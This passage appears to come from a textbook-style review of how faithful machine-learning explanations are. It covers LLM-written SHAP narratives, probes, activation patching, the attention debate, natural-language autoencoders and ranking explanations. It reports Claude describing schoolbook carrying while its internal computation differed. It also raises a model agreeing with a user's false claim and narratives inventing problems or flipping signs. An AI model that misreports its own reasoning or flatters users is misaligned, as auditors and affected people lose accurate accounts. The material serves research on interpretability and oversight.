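A phrase like "because of your income" implies a direction even though it contains no plus or minus sign. To find out whether such phrases match the numbers behind them, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used a second language model to take apart the narratives that other language models had written from SHAP tables. Without seeing the SHAP values, it recorded three things for each input in the text:

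- its rank, meaning its place in the order of importance, regardless of sign
- its sign, +1 or −1, depending on whether the text says that it raised or lowered the score
- its value, such as "2 goals", if the text gives one

A program then compares the entries that the second model found with the table. Rank, sign and value accuracy are each the number of correct entries divided by the number found. Suppose a narrative covers four inputs, swaps two of them in the order of importance, gets one direction wrong and states two values correctly. Its rank accuracy is 2/4, its sign accuracy 3/4 and its value accuracy 2/2. A single swap makes two ranks wrong, so rank accuracy looks worse than a reader might expect, while leaving out a value does not lower value accuracy.

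All three scores measure agreement with the table. A narrative with perfect sign accuracy still inherits any fault in the SHAP values and can mislead a reader who doesn't know the baseline.

The extraction step seems reliable. When Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the SHAP values among the inputs before 60 narratives were written, the check found errors in all 60. They also ran it on 60 narratives that team members had written by hand. It flagged 8, and on inspection 7 of those contained a mistake or an ambiguous phrase.

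The main experiment used 20 cases each from football awards, German credit applications and student grades. The table shows the range over four runs, in per cent. The last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers deliberately reversed the SHAP table.

| Writer | Rank accuracy | Sign accuracy | Value accuracy | Signs restored after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90–98 | 98–99 | 96–99 | 29–31 |
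| Llama 3 70B | 82–83 | 96 | 99–100 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88–91 | 98–99 | 98 | 24–27 |
| Mistral Large | 84–87 | 98–100 | 98–99 | 15–18 |
| Humans | 94–97 | 97–98 | 93–95 | – |

On ordinary tables, the language models reported directions about as accurately as the researchers did when the prompt clearly told them to emphasise each input's rank and sign. Sign accuracy dropped to between 77% and 92% with a short prompt that contained the same data but left out that instruction.

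### When the table looks wrong

For the reversal test, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues flipped every sign in the table and reversed the order of importance, but left the input values alone. A table might now show that scoring five goals lowered a team's chance of an award. If the language models had copied the altered table with their usual rate of slips, about 4% of the signs they reported would have matched the original. Instead, 15% to 31% did. The models had changed some signs back without ever seeing the original table.

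In the student data, the models most often did this for the number of classes a student had failed in the past. It is hard to explain sensibly how past failures could improve a student's prospects. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suspect that the models fall back on general knowledge when a table contradicts it. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) suggests that expectations based on feature names similarly lead language models to mistake the direction of effects in their own financial classifications.

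The models' corrections were right in this experiment only because the researchers had falsified the table. On a genuine table, the same corrections would be a serious fault. If a lender's model has learned to count past defaults in an applicant's favor, the unexpected sign in the table is evidence of the problem, and an explanation that changes it to the expected one hides that evidence.

A fully reversed table is an extreme case, though, because almost everything in it clashes with common sense and with the prediction it is supposed to explain. The 15% to 31% figures don't measure how often models alter a genuine table with one or two surprising signs.

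### An audit of one credit narrative

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, found such alterations in a system they had built. It combines five models to predict loan defaults, and they trained and tested it on a public set of 32,581 applications. For each applicant, the system averages SHAP and LIME attributions and passes the four largest to phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, which writes a short explanation for a loan officer. The prompt gives the direction of each effect in words and numbers.

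Pratama and Tseng check the text in three ways:

1. Membership: every factor that the text names must be among those the prompt supplied as drivers.
2. Direction: if the text says that a factor raised or lowered the risk, the sign of the attribution must agree.
3. Coverage: the text must mention the driver with the largest attribution.

They applied the checks to a 34-year-old tenant with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The system predicted a 94% probability of default. The narrative was fluent and correctly described the risk as high, but it failed all three checks.

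| Factor | Attribution | What the narrative says |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.3297 | nothing |
| Venture as the purpose | −0.0720 | raises risk |
| Income | −0.0569 | raises risk |
| Age | −0.0092 | raises risk |

The narrative named four factors and got the direction wrong for all but the applicant's housing status, which did raise the risk. Age was not among the drivers in the prompt, but the prompt gave phi-2 the applicant's whole profile, which included age. The loan amount had an attribution about three times the next largest, and a loan as big as a year's income is the obvious reason for concern. A loan officer who relied on the text would not know that a smaller loan might be worth discussing.

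Pratama and Tseng think that phi-2's prior beliefs, such as that high income is good and venture lending is speculative, overrode the numbers. That could explain the error about the venture, but not the one about income, where phi-2 contradicted both the attribution and the belief that a high income lowers risk. A simpler explanation that fits all three errors is that the prompt described the risk as high and asked for the key factors, so phi-2 presented everything it mentioned as a cause of high risk.

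They also connect the failure to signs that vary between applicants. Among the 100 applicants for whom they calculated SHAP values, the attribution for income had its more common sign in only 53%, which they call close to a coin flip. The figure was 59% for the loan amount and 79% for the loan as a share of income. But phi-2 had to describe only one applicant, whose income had a negative attribution, and the signs for the other 99 weren't needed for that.

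A figure like 53% can also arise when more income lowers the predicted risk for every applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues show that when a model adds up a separate effect for each input, the SHAP value of an input is its effect minus its average effect. Suppose every extra $10,000 of income lowers the predicted risk by one percentage point, and the average income is $60,000. Someone who earns $50,000 gets +1 point for income, and someone who earns $70,000 gets −1. If half the applicants earn less than the average, half get a positive value and the rest a negative one. Pratama and Tseng suggest that income interacts with the size of the loan, which may well be true of their model, but a share of 53% isn't enough to establish it. A better test would be to raise each applicant's income slightly and record which way the prediction moves.

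Pratama and Tseng audited a single narrative from a small model, and they acknowledge that this gives no failure rate. The audit does prove that supplying the correct signs in the prompt is not enough to get them into the text. They recommend running the three checks on every narrative and using a fixed template when any check fails. They say the checks need no further model calls, but this is true only after the narrative's claims about each factor have been identified. Identifying them is the hard part for free text, and Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used a second language model to do it.

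He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, make checking the narrative against the SHAP table part of the writing process. One language model writes the narrative and a second extracts the ranks, signs and values from it. These are compared with the table, and a third model gives the first model corrections to make, such as changing an influence from positive to negative.

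### Five language models and four kinds of decision

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reports error rates, which the credit audit lacks. The study used 100 people with unfavourable outcomes from each of four data sets: German credit applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese school students and US law school applicants. A random forest made the predictions. The decisions based on them, such as refusing a promotion to someone likely to leave, were partly hypothetical. Five language models then explained each decision from a prompt containing the person's profile and the three largest SHAP values. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

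| Model | Value | Rank | Sign | Sign, German credit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 92.4 | 98.6 | 98.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 90.6 | 94.4 | 92.7 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 80.5 | 89.7 | 81.0 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 72.8 | 76.2 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 72.5 | 71.2 | 60.5 |

All five models copied numbers well, but the two small ones got about a quarter of the directions wrong. In 86% of the direction errors, the narrative presented something that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The small models did this with 51% to 59% of the helpful factors, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 3%. The error about the credit applicant's income was also of this kind.

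German credit was the hardest data set because the random forest treated some bad-sounding values as signs of lower risk: no checking account, no or unknown savings, and a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o mini never described these effects correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so in 80% to 94% of cases. The SHAP tables were genuine, so the tendency that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues found with falsified tables also appears without tampering, at least in weaker models.

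For a third of the students, all three of the main factors pointed towards passing, so nothing in the table could justify the decision. Mistral Large and Ministral 14B then invented problems, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". The set-up made this more likely because Van den Bulck and colleagues assigned remedial classes to any student with a predicted risk of failing above 10%, a threshold chosen partly to produce enough cases. SHAP explains how a prediction differs from an average, so it may not explain why a student's risk was just above 10%. It would be faithful to tell the student that the main factors counted in their favour but their predicted risk was still over the limit.

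### Why some groups got worse explanations

Van den Bulck and colleagues also tested whether narratives are less faithful for some groups than for others. They found 19 significant differences in faithfulness, all in the three less accurate models. To find the cause, they generated narratives with the person's sex, age and other protected attributes in the prompt, without them, and with one of them changed. The random forest never used these attributes.

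The clearest case involved GPT-4o mini and the Saudi employees. Having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini's narratives described it as counting against the employee in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. Among the women, 53% had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men. As a result, the narratives gave the right direction of the most important factor for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

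Age showed the same pattern, with accuracy of 34% for employees aged 21 to 30 and 67% for older ones. When the researchers replaced only the age in the younger employees' prompts with an older age band, accuracy barely changed, from 34% to 32%. GPT-4o mini made the same mistake about experience for everyone, but it affected young people and women more because more of them had the experience value that triggered it.

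Leaving the protected attributes out of the prompt did not solve the problem, and in one case it made an error more frequent. GPT-4o mini sometimes replaced a Saudi employee's real value with a more common one, telling people who had job offers from elsewhere that they had few. It did this in 20 of 38 cases without the protected attributes and in 6 of 38 with them.

Other differences did come from the protected attributes. When the prompt gave the race of law school applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added, for 38% of non-white applicants but only 12% of white ones, a statement that race and gender had played no role. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white reduced their figure to 10%. The statement was true, but narratives were limited to 250 words, and those that included it covered fewer of the applicant's other characteristics. GPT-4o mini told some students that their poor health affected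 the outcome, although the prompt stated that the random forest had not used health. Leaving health out of the prompt almost entirely removed this failure of membership.

The study used only one prompt and one narrative per case. A single language model extracted the claims, and its results were fully correct for 94 of the 100 narratives the researchers checked by hand. The study covered only unfavourable decisions, so it can't show whether models make the opposite mistake after an approval and describe an applicant's weaknesses as strengths. When the prompt left out the protected attributes, no significant group differences remained with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, though small ones could easily go undetected in samples of 100 people. Based on these results, a lender that runs a small model on its own computers to keep data private would send applicants less accurate explanations.

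## Citing the internal states the model used

Of the four lines for film A, only "You probably want something short" refers to something inside the recommender. The formula computes the latent state h as an intermediate step between the inputs and the score. Tests that only change inputs can't establish that such a state exists.

Suppose an engineer replaces the formula with a lookup table that lists film A's score for each of the 16 possible viewers. For the viewer with all four inputs at 1, the program finds the matching row and returns the stored score, 4. It does no multiplication and has no state h. Every viewer gets the same score as before, so comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the Shapley values don't change. But the line about wanting something short describes a step in the formula that the table doesn't have.

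An engineer has to look inside the two programs to tell them apart. The formula contains a value h, which the table lacks. If the engineer sets h to 0 and keeps x3 and x4 at 1, film A's score falls from 4 to 1, below film B's 2.5.

### Do internal states belong in an explanation?

The engineer might switch to the table overnight to save computing time. Everyone would still get the same recommendations, so it seems odd to say that the line under film A had become unfaithful. Viewers also can't act on h, only on the inputs behind it.

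Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, use a definition of this kind for language models. They treat an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments on the prompt can check, not as an account of the model's internal computation. In one of their cases, the language model Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. When the parameters were named "a" and "b" instead, it made the mistake in 1 of 30. The explanation that the names misled Gemma is useful, and this experiment supports it without examining the model's internals.

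The case for requiring explanations to cite internal states is stronger when nobody can test every input. Film A has 16 possible viewers, but a language model has more possible prompts than anyone could test. Two models can give the same outputs on every tested prompt and differ on the next one, and knowing how each model works may help predict where they differ.

Some questions are also directly about the model's internal states. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives the example of a model that agrees with a user's false claim. An auditor would like to know whether the model recognised the claim as false and agreed anyway, or was confused, and the reply may be the same in both cases. The model's behaviour on another prompt, such as a neutral question about the same fact, would often distinguish them, but the auditor has to think of the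 right prompt. An internal state can suggest what to try.

How much an explanation has to get right depends on what it states. "It is late and your last session was cut short, and together these raised the score" is true of both the formula and the table, while "The system estimated that you want something short" is true only of the formula. An explanation can therefore be faithful without mentioning any internal state, but if it mentions one, evidence about inputs is not enough to support it. The line on the service's website is vague enough to be read as either kind of explanation.

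### Decoding a state and changing it

Being able to decode a state is the weakest evidence for it. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property. But the network may not use that information, and the probe may have computed part of the property itself. For example, a probe with access to x3 and x4 in the lookup-table program can recover h for every viewer by adding them and checking whether the sum is above 1.5, although the program never computes h.

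A correlation between the state and the output is somewhat better evidence, but it can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the engineer keeps the table and adds code that computes h and logs it. Across the 16 viewers, the logged h correlates at 0.76 with film A's score, the same as in the formula. But the logged h has no effect on the score, and only an intervention reveals this.

| Recommender | Can a probe recover h? | Correlation of h with the score | Score after setting h to 0 |
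|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | yes | 0.76 | 1 |
| Table with a log | yes | 0.76 | 4 |
| Table only | yes | no h to measure | no h to set |

A common intervention in neural networks is activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run of the model into another and see whether the output changes. In a related experiment from 2025, Anthropic's researchers asked its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and activated one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap showed that the answer depended on the Texas feature, whereas a probe could have shown only that the activations contained "Texas". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses this experiment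 as its benchmark for a good test.

Šekrst and Geld point out that these features belonged to a substitute model, which the researchers had trained to imitate Claude using more readable parts. The answer "Sacramento" came from Claude itself, so the experiment tested the original model, but the description of what was changed still relied on the substitute.

Interventions, like removal tests, can create conditions that never occur in normal use. Here, h is never 0 when x3 and x4 are both 1. The formula can handle this combination, but a neural network might react to an unfamiliar internal state as unpredictably as ResNet-50 reacted to black squares. Copying the activation from a real run reduces the risk, though the copied value may still be inconsistent with the rest of the network's state.

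### Causal abstraction

Setting h to 0 shows that h matters, but not what it stands for. Consider two descriptions of it:

- **Short session:** h stands for "it is late and the last session was cut short", and adds 3 to the score.
- **Late hour:** h stands for "it is late", and adds 3 to the score if the last session was also cut short.

Both descriptions give the correct score for all 16 viewers. An interchange intervention can distinguish them by inserting the value of h from one viewer's run into another's. In this test, the usual viewer has all inputs at 1, and the inserted h comes from someone for whom it is late but whose last session was not cut short. That person's h is 0, so the score falls to 1, as the short-session description predicts. The late-hour description predicts 4, because it is late for both viewers and the usual viewer's session was cut short.

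In general, if b is the viewer who receives the state and s is the viewer who supplies it, the results are:

- actual score = 2·b1 − b2 + 3·s3·s4
- late-hour prediction = 2·b1 − b2 + 3·s3·b4

There are 16 × 16 = 256 ways to choose the two viewers. The short-session description is right for all of them. The late-hour description is right for 192, or 75%, and is wrong when it is late for the supplier and the two viewers differ on whether the last session was cut short.

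A description that predicts the result of every such swap is a causal abstraction of the model. This requirement is much stricter than matching scores, and it provides a precise test of the fifth demand on explanations, that any internal state they cite is one the model computed and used. For a large network, researchers can try only a sample of swaps. They also have to decide which activations correspond to the state in their description, and the more freedom they allow themselves in that choice, the easier it is to find a match that means little.

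### The dispute over attention

Attention weights are easy to read because each word gets a positive number and the numbers add up to 1. Researchers once treated them as a built-in explanation. In two 2019 papers, researchers disagreed about whether the weights explain anything.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as gradients and the effect of leaving the word out. They then shuffled the weights in one experiment, and in another searched for "adversarial" weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than a small amount. They used seven data sets for classifying texts, two for answering questions and one for judging pairs of sentences.

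They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and at most ln 2, or about 0.69:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ), where m is the average of p and q.

Very different attention weights can produce the same prediction. For example, a hypothetical classifier is given the text "brilliant and moving". It assigns "brilliant" and "moving" a value of 1 each and "and" a value of 0, then averages these values using its attention weights. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the result is 0.8 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.9. With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, it is also 0.9. The divergence between the two sets of weights is 0.31, almost half the maximum, and the most important word in an explanation based on them would change from "brilliant" to "moving". Jain and Wallace found highly divergent alternatives for a significant number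 of real examples, and argued that each could be an equally plausible explanation of the same output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them, and had looked for new weights separately for each example. A working network has to produce the weights for every text with the same parameters. They therefore trained a complete second network to make the same predictions with different attention. Its training objective, which it had to make as small as possible, had the form

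difference in predictions − λ · difference in attention,

where a larger λ puts more pressure on the attention to differ. If the predictions quickly get worse as the attention moves away from the original, the weights are hard to manipulate and have a better claim to explain the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked how much attention varies when the same network trains from different random seeds, and whether a network does just as well with equal weights for all words. If it does, its attention can hardly explain much. They concluded that Jain and Wallace had not ruled out attention as an explanation, though it might be only one of several.

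Finding one change that leaves the output unchanged is weak evidence that a state doesn't matter. Film A's score is 4, the sum of the terms 2, −1 and 3. Changing the terms to 1, 0 and 3 gives the same score, although the terms for space films and slow dramas both affect it. Jain and Wallace searched for exactly this kind of change. Their result still counts against the claim that the weights are the only possible explanation.

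In later work, the result depended on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) trained an adversary in the same way and produced different attention for text classification, but could not for question answering or for judging pairs of sentences. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argued that a large divergence is hard to interpret without knowing which explanations would be plausible for the data, since the new weights may pick out other good evidence.

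In 2024 it was still unsettled whether attention weights explain a model's output. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argued that the formal arguments against attention as explanation were wrong, and that the parts of the attention matrices that affect the output do have a causal role. Few would now accept raw attention weights as an explanation without checking that they affect the output.

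### SHAP inside a language model

Individual activations in a language model are hard to name because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. Researchers often separate these with a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts its input into an internal code and learns to reconstruct the input from that code. The code has many units, called features, but only a few are active at a time, so it represents each activation as a combination of a few features. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept. As Šekrst and Geld note, the training rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not the features are readable, so people have to work out the names afterwards.

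In October 2026, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* tested whether attribution methods can identify the features that matter. The experiment used GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. The researchers trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to tell positive from negative film reviews using these features. The probes were right 76% and 74% of the time, respectively. SHAP and other methods then divided the probes' scores among the features.

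The researchers measured the features' real effects by increasing 116 features one at a time and recording the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's numbers and these effects, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The importance column ignores signs, and asterisks mark results that were significant after correction for multiple tests.

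| Probe | Method | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | The probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural network | Gradient × distance from baseline | 0.20 | −0.03 |

For the neural-network probe, the three attribution methods agreed with each other on importance (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) much better than they agreed with the measured effects. Agreement among methods is poor evidence that any of them is right, as it is when explanations of a loan decision agree on sign.

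The near-zero correlations for direction are weaker evidence against SHAP than they look, because the study averaged each feature's SHAP values over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe, that average equals the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activation in those sentences and its mean activation in 100 reference sentences. Both samples came from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is small and its sign is largely due to chance. The probe's weights, which don't include this difference, predicted direction best. SHAP values for individual sentences also did much better than the averages, though still poorly. When the researchers switched off features that were active in a sentence, the correlations for the linear probe were 0.14 with the individual values and −0.31 with the averages. For the neural network, they were 0.09 and −0.44.

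SHAP described the probes, but the measured effects of the interventions were on GPT-2's choice of words. A probe can rely on a feature that GPT-2 ignores at that point, just as a probe could read h from the engineer's log. The researchers chose this comparison because people use such attributions to draw conclusions about the language model.

Another test used pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. When the edit added a phrase such as "it was wonderful", SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that had not 79% of the time (chance is 50%). When the edit deleted the only emotional word, it did so 52% of the time. The researchers suspect that a deletion changes many features by amounts too small to detect. All of these results come from one small, old model and one task, so they are a reason to check attributions of internal features by intervention, but they don't show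 how often such attributions fail in current models.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a clear case of a model giving a correct answer but a false account of its steps. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59 and found two parallel paths. One path estimated the sum. The other worked out the last digit, using features that responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The model combined "somewhere in the nineties" with "ends in 5" to get 95.

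When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing 5 and carrying the 1, then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This explanation gives a valid method and the right inputs and result, but it doesn't describe the computation the researchers found. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and learned to do addition separately, using whatever internal method worked.

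This is the lookup-table problem in a real model. Carrying and the two-path method both give 95, and both give the right answer to any other sum if they work properly, so no list of correct answers could have shown that the account was false. The evidence had to come from the model's internal states. As in the Dallas experiment, it was obtained through a readable substitute model, so it has the same limitation.

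### Latent factors in recommenders

Latent factors are the numbers in the lists that many recommenders learn for each user and each film. The standard method, matrix factorisation, multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results to get a score. It learns the factors from ratings alone, and many different sets of factors give identical scores:

| | User's factors | Film's factors | Score |
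|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 1 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Version 2 | 3 and −1 | 2 and 1 | 6 − 1 = 5 |

Version 2 replaces every user's factors a and b with a + b and a − b, and every film's factors c and d with (c + d)/2 and (c − d)/2. This leaves all the scores unchanged. In version 1 both factors raise the film's score, while in version 2 the second lowers it. An engineer can intervene on the factors of whichever version the service uses, so a statement like "your second factor lowered this score" can be faithful. But that doesn't make it a discovery about the user's taste, because another training run might produce the other version.

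The film recommender that Manderlier and colleagues built restricts this freedom. The predicted ratings of its five user types must stay on the same 1-to-5 scale as real ratings, and a user's shares of the types can't be negative and must add up to 1. Suppose a user is 50% type A, 30% type B and 20% type C, and these types would rate a film 5, 3 and 4. The predicted rating is 2.5 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 4.2. If an engineer removes type A and scales up the other two shares so that they total 100%, the prediction falls to 3.4. This intervention would support an explanation that stresses what type A likes.

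Turning the numbers into words is less reliable. Manderlier and colleagues gave a language model each type's predicted ratings with the films' titles and genres, and it wrote descriptions such as "The Thrill Seeker", who likes "high-energy experiences". The recommender had learned from ratings alone, with no data on genres or plots. A type might rate certain films highly because they are famous, and the language model could still describe the pattern as a love of thrills. In the prompt for the final explanations, the researchers also asked for a mix of preferences instead of a single type's perspective, which makes it harder to check a sentence against the type that contributed most.

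The explanations are faithful by design only in that they start from states the recommender uses. Manderlier and colleagues measured how people rated the explanations, but did not measure whether the wording matched each type's contribution. They preferred five types as a compromise between accuracy and a set of distinct, meaningful types, although three predicted unseen ratings slightly better, with an average error of 0.83 against 0.85 on the 1-to-5 scale.

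### Translating activations into text

A newer approach trains a language model to describe activations in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two networks. A verbalizer receives one activation, a long list of numbers, and writes a description. A reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recreate the activation. Training rewards both for making the recreated activation, ĥ, as close as possible to the original, h. The success measure is the fraction of variance explained:

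FVE = 1 − (average squared distance between h and ĥ) / (average squared distance between h and the mean activation).

The reconstruction score is 0 for always guessing the mean activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models. The verbalizer wrote nonsense if training started from an unmodified copy of the model, so the researchers first trained it to summarize the text the model had just read.

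The researchers tested some descriptions by intervening on the model's activations. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. At the end of that line, the description of its activation already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions back into activations. They added the difference between the two to the model's activation. About half the time, the model's next line changed to match, most often ending in "mouse" or "house".

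Šekrst and Geld argue that good reconstruction doesn't make a description true. For example, suppose a verbalizer for film A's recommender writes "the viewer has a cold" whenever h is 1 and "the viewer is healthy" whenever h is 0. A reconstructor can learn this code and recover h perfectly, for an FVE of 1, though the recommender has no information about colds. Editing "has a cold" to "is healthy" would also lower film A's score from 4 to 1. This intervention would show that h affects the score, but the description would still be false.

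The rhyme experiment is better evidence than this, because researchers could predict a specific result from the new words. Nobody would expect a private code for "rabbit" to produce "mouse" when an editor writes "mouse". It is harder to establish what kind of state the description refers to. In another experiment, Opus 4.6 favoured even numbers because its instructions said they earned a reward, and it switched towards odd ones after the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence of the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit would have the same effect if the state were a stored copy of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output.

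### How reliable the translations are

The descriptions contain many false details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked the systems that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for four open models. A language model split each description into claims and compared them with the text that the explained model had read. In another test, a language model used only the description to answer questions about that text, such as what its topic or sentiment was.

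| Model explained | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 85% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76% | 86% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% | 83% |

Descriptions tend to get the general subject right, so they can be useful even when most of their details are wrong. For a text about a singer's real name, for example, one description was correct that the text was giving a real name, but it contained several different made-up names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same tendency and recommend reading descriptions for themes. They also trust a claim more when it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring words.

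This check could count a description as unsupported even if it correctly reported a plan to rhyme with "rabbit" before the word had appeared. The percentages are therefore not error rates for claims about the model's internal states. Intervention matters because there are no known correct answers to check such claims against.

It is also unclear how much information the descriptions add beyond the original text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1, the better method answered 64% of questions correctly from activations, and the same language model also scored 64% when it read the original text instead. With Ministral, reading the text worked better, at 68% against 61%. When the verbalizer knew facts that the explained model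 did not, it often answered from its own knowledge, so a correct answer could still be unreliable evidence about the explained model.

Bazzani and Mossing got a more favourable result with the newer method. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For nearly all of the 32 phrasings of each question, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. The activations evidently contained information that the model didn't use when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the information could also be inferred from the text.

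In a harder test, Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. It worked either from the original conversation alone or with help from one of three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders. None of the tools improved its predictions. The natural language descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour. The researchers didn't let the predictor change activations, because it could then have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

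The tools are more useful for finding ideas to test. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, descriptions of its activations repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, confirming the suspicion independently of the descriptions.

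Better reconstruction does not necessarily make the descriptions more faithful. When Lek and colleagues trained systems for three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing found that every ability they tracked improved early in training. Later, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period or the technique behind a mathematical answer, even though the reconstruction score kept rising. A verbalizer can score well by repeating details of the text that help identify the activation, instead of describing the reasoning that an auditor wants to see.

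## Explaining why one item was ranked above another

The line "You watch space films" faithfully explains film A's score, because the habit added 2 points. It doesn't explain why film A ranked above film B, because the habit added 2 points to film B's score too. If the viewer had never watched a space film, both scores would have been 2 points lower and film A would still have come first.

Subtracting one formula from the other shows what decided the order:

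margin = (2·x1 − x2 + 3·x3·x4) − (2·x1 + 0.5) = −x2 + 3·x3·x4 − 0.5

The terms for space films cancel out. For the viewer with all four inputs at 1, the margin is −1 + 3 − 0.5 = 1.5. The late hour and the cut-short session together put film A ahead, and the taste for slow dramas reduced its lead. The 0.5 is a constant advantage for film B that applies to every viewer. A service that already has Shapley values for both films can subtract film B's from film A's to get the values for the margin. Film A's are 2, −1, 1.5 and 1.5, and film B's are 2, 0, 0 and 0, which leaves 0, −1, 1.5 and 1.5.

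A factor can also decide the order without affecting the winner's score. Suppose film C would have scored 4.5, but the viewer's dislike of subtitles lowers its score to 2.5. That dislike is why film A ranks above film C. But it isn't an input to film A's score, so even a perfect attribution of that score would leave it out.

### One score, one pair or a whole list

Singh and Anand (2018), in *Interpreting search result rankings through intent modeling*, distinguish why a search engine treats a document as relevant from why it ranks one document above another. They also ask how the engine interprets the query, which concerns the whole list.

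One method explains a ranking by finding extra search words. It adds words to the query, passes the query to a simple ranker with a readable formula, and keeps the words that make this ranker match the original order for as many pairs of documents as possible. In one example, two rankers respond to "afghan flag" with different top documents, both about Americans. The words for the first ranker include "war", "soldier" and "defeat", and those for the second include "mast", "tourist" and "anthem". A user can see from these words that the first ranker has tied the query to the war.

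Singh and Anand measure how well the simple ranker reproduces the list with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical lists and −1 for reversed lists, and it weights every pair of items equally. In a list of ten, swapping the top two items leaves 44 pairs in the same order and 1 in the opposite order, so tau is 43/45, or about 0.96. Swapping the bottom two gives the same value, though a viewer who looks only at the first recommendation would notice only the swap at the top.

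An explanation can do well on scores and badly on order, or the reverse. The Shapley values and LIME's unweighted regression give two linear formulas for film A, which differ only in LIME's constant of −0.75. Both methods reproduce film B's formula exactly. Across the 16 possible viewers, the two formulas compare as follows:

| Formula for film A | Score exactly right | Order right | Tie | Order wrong | Average tau |
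|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| LIME | 0 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 0.50 |

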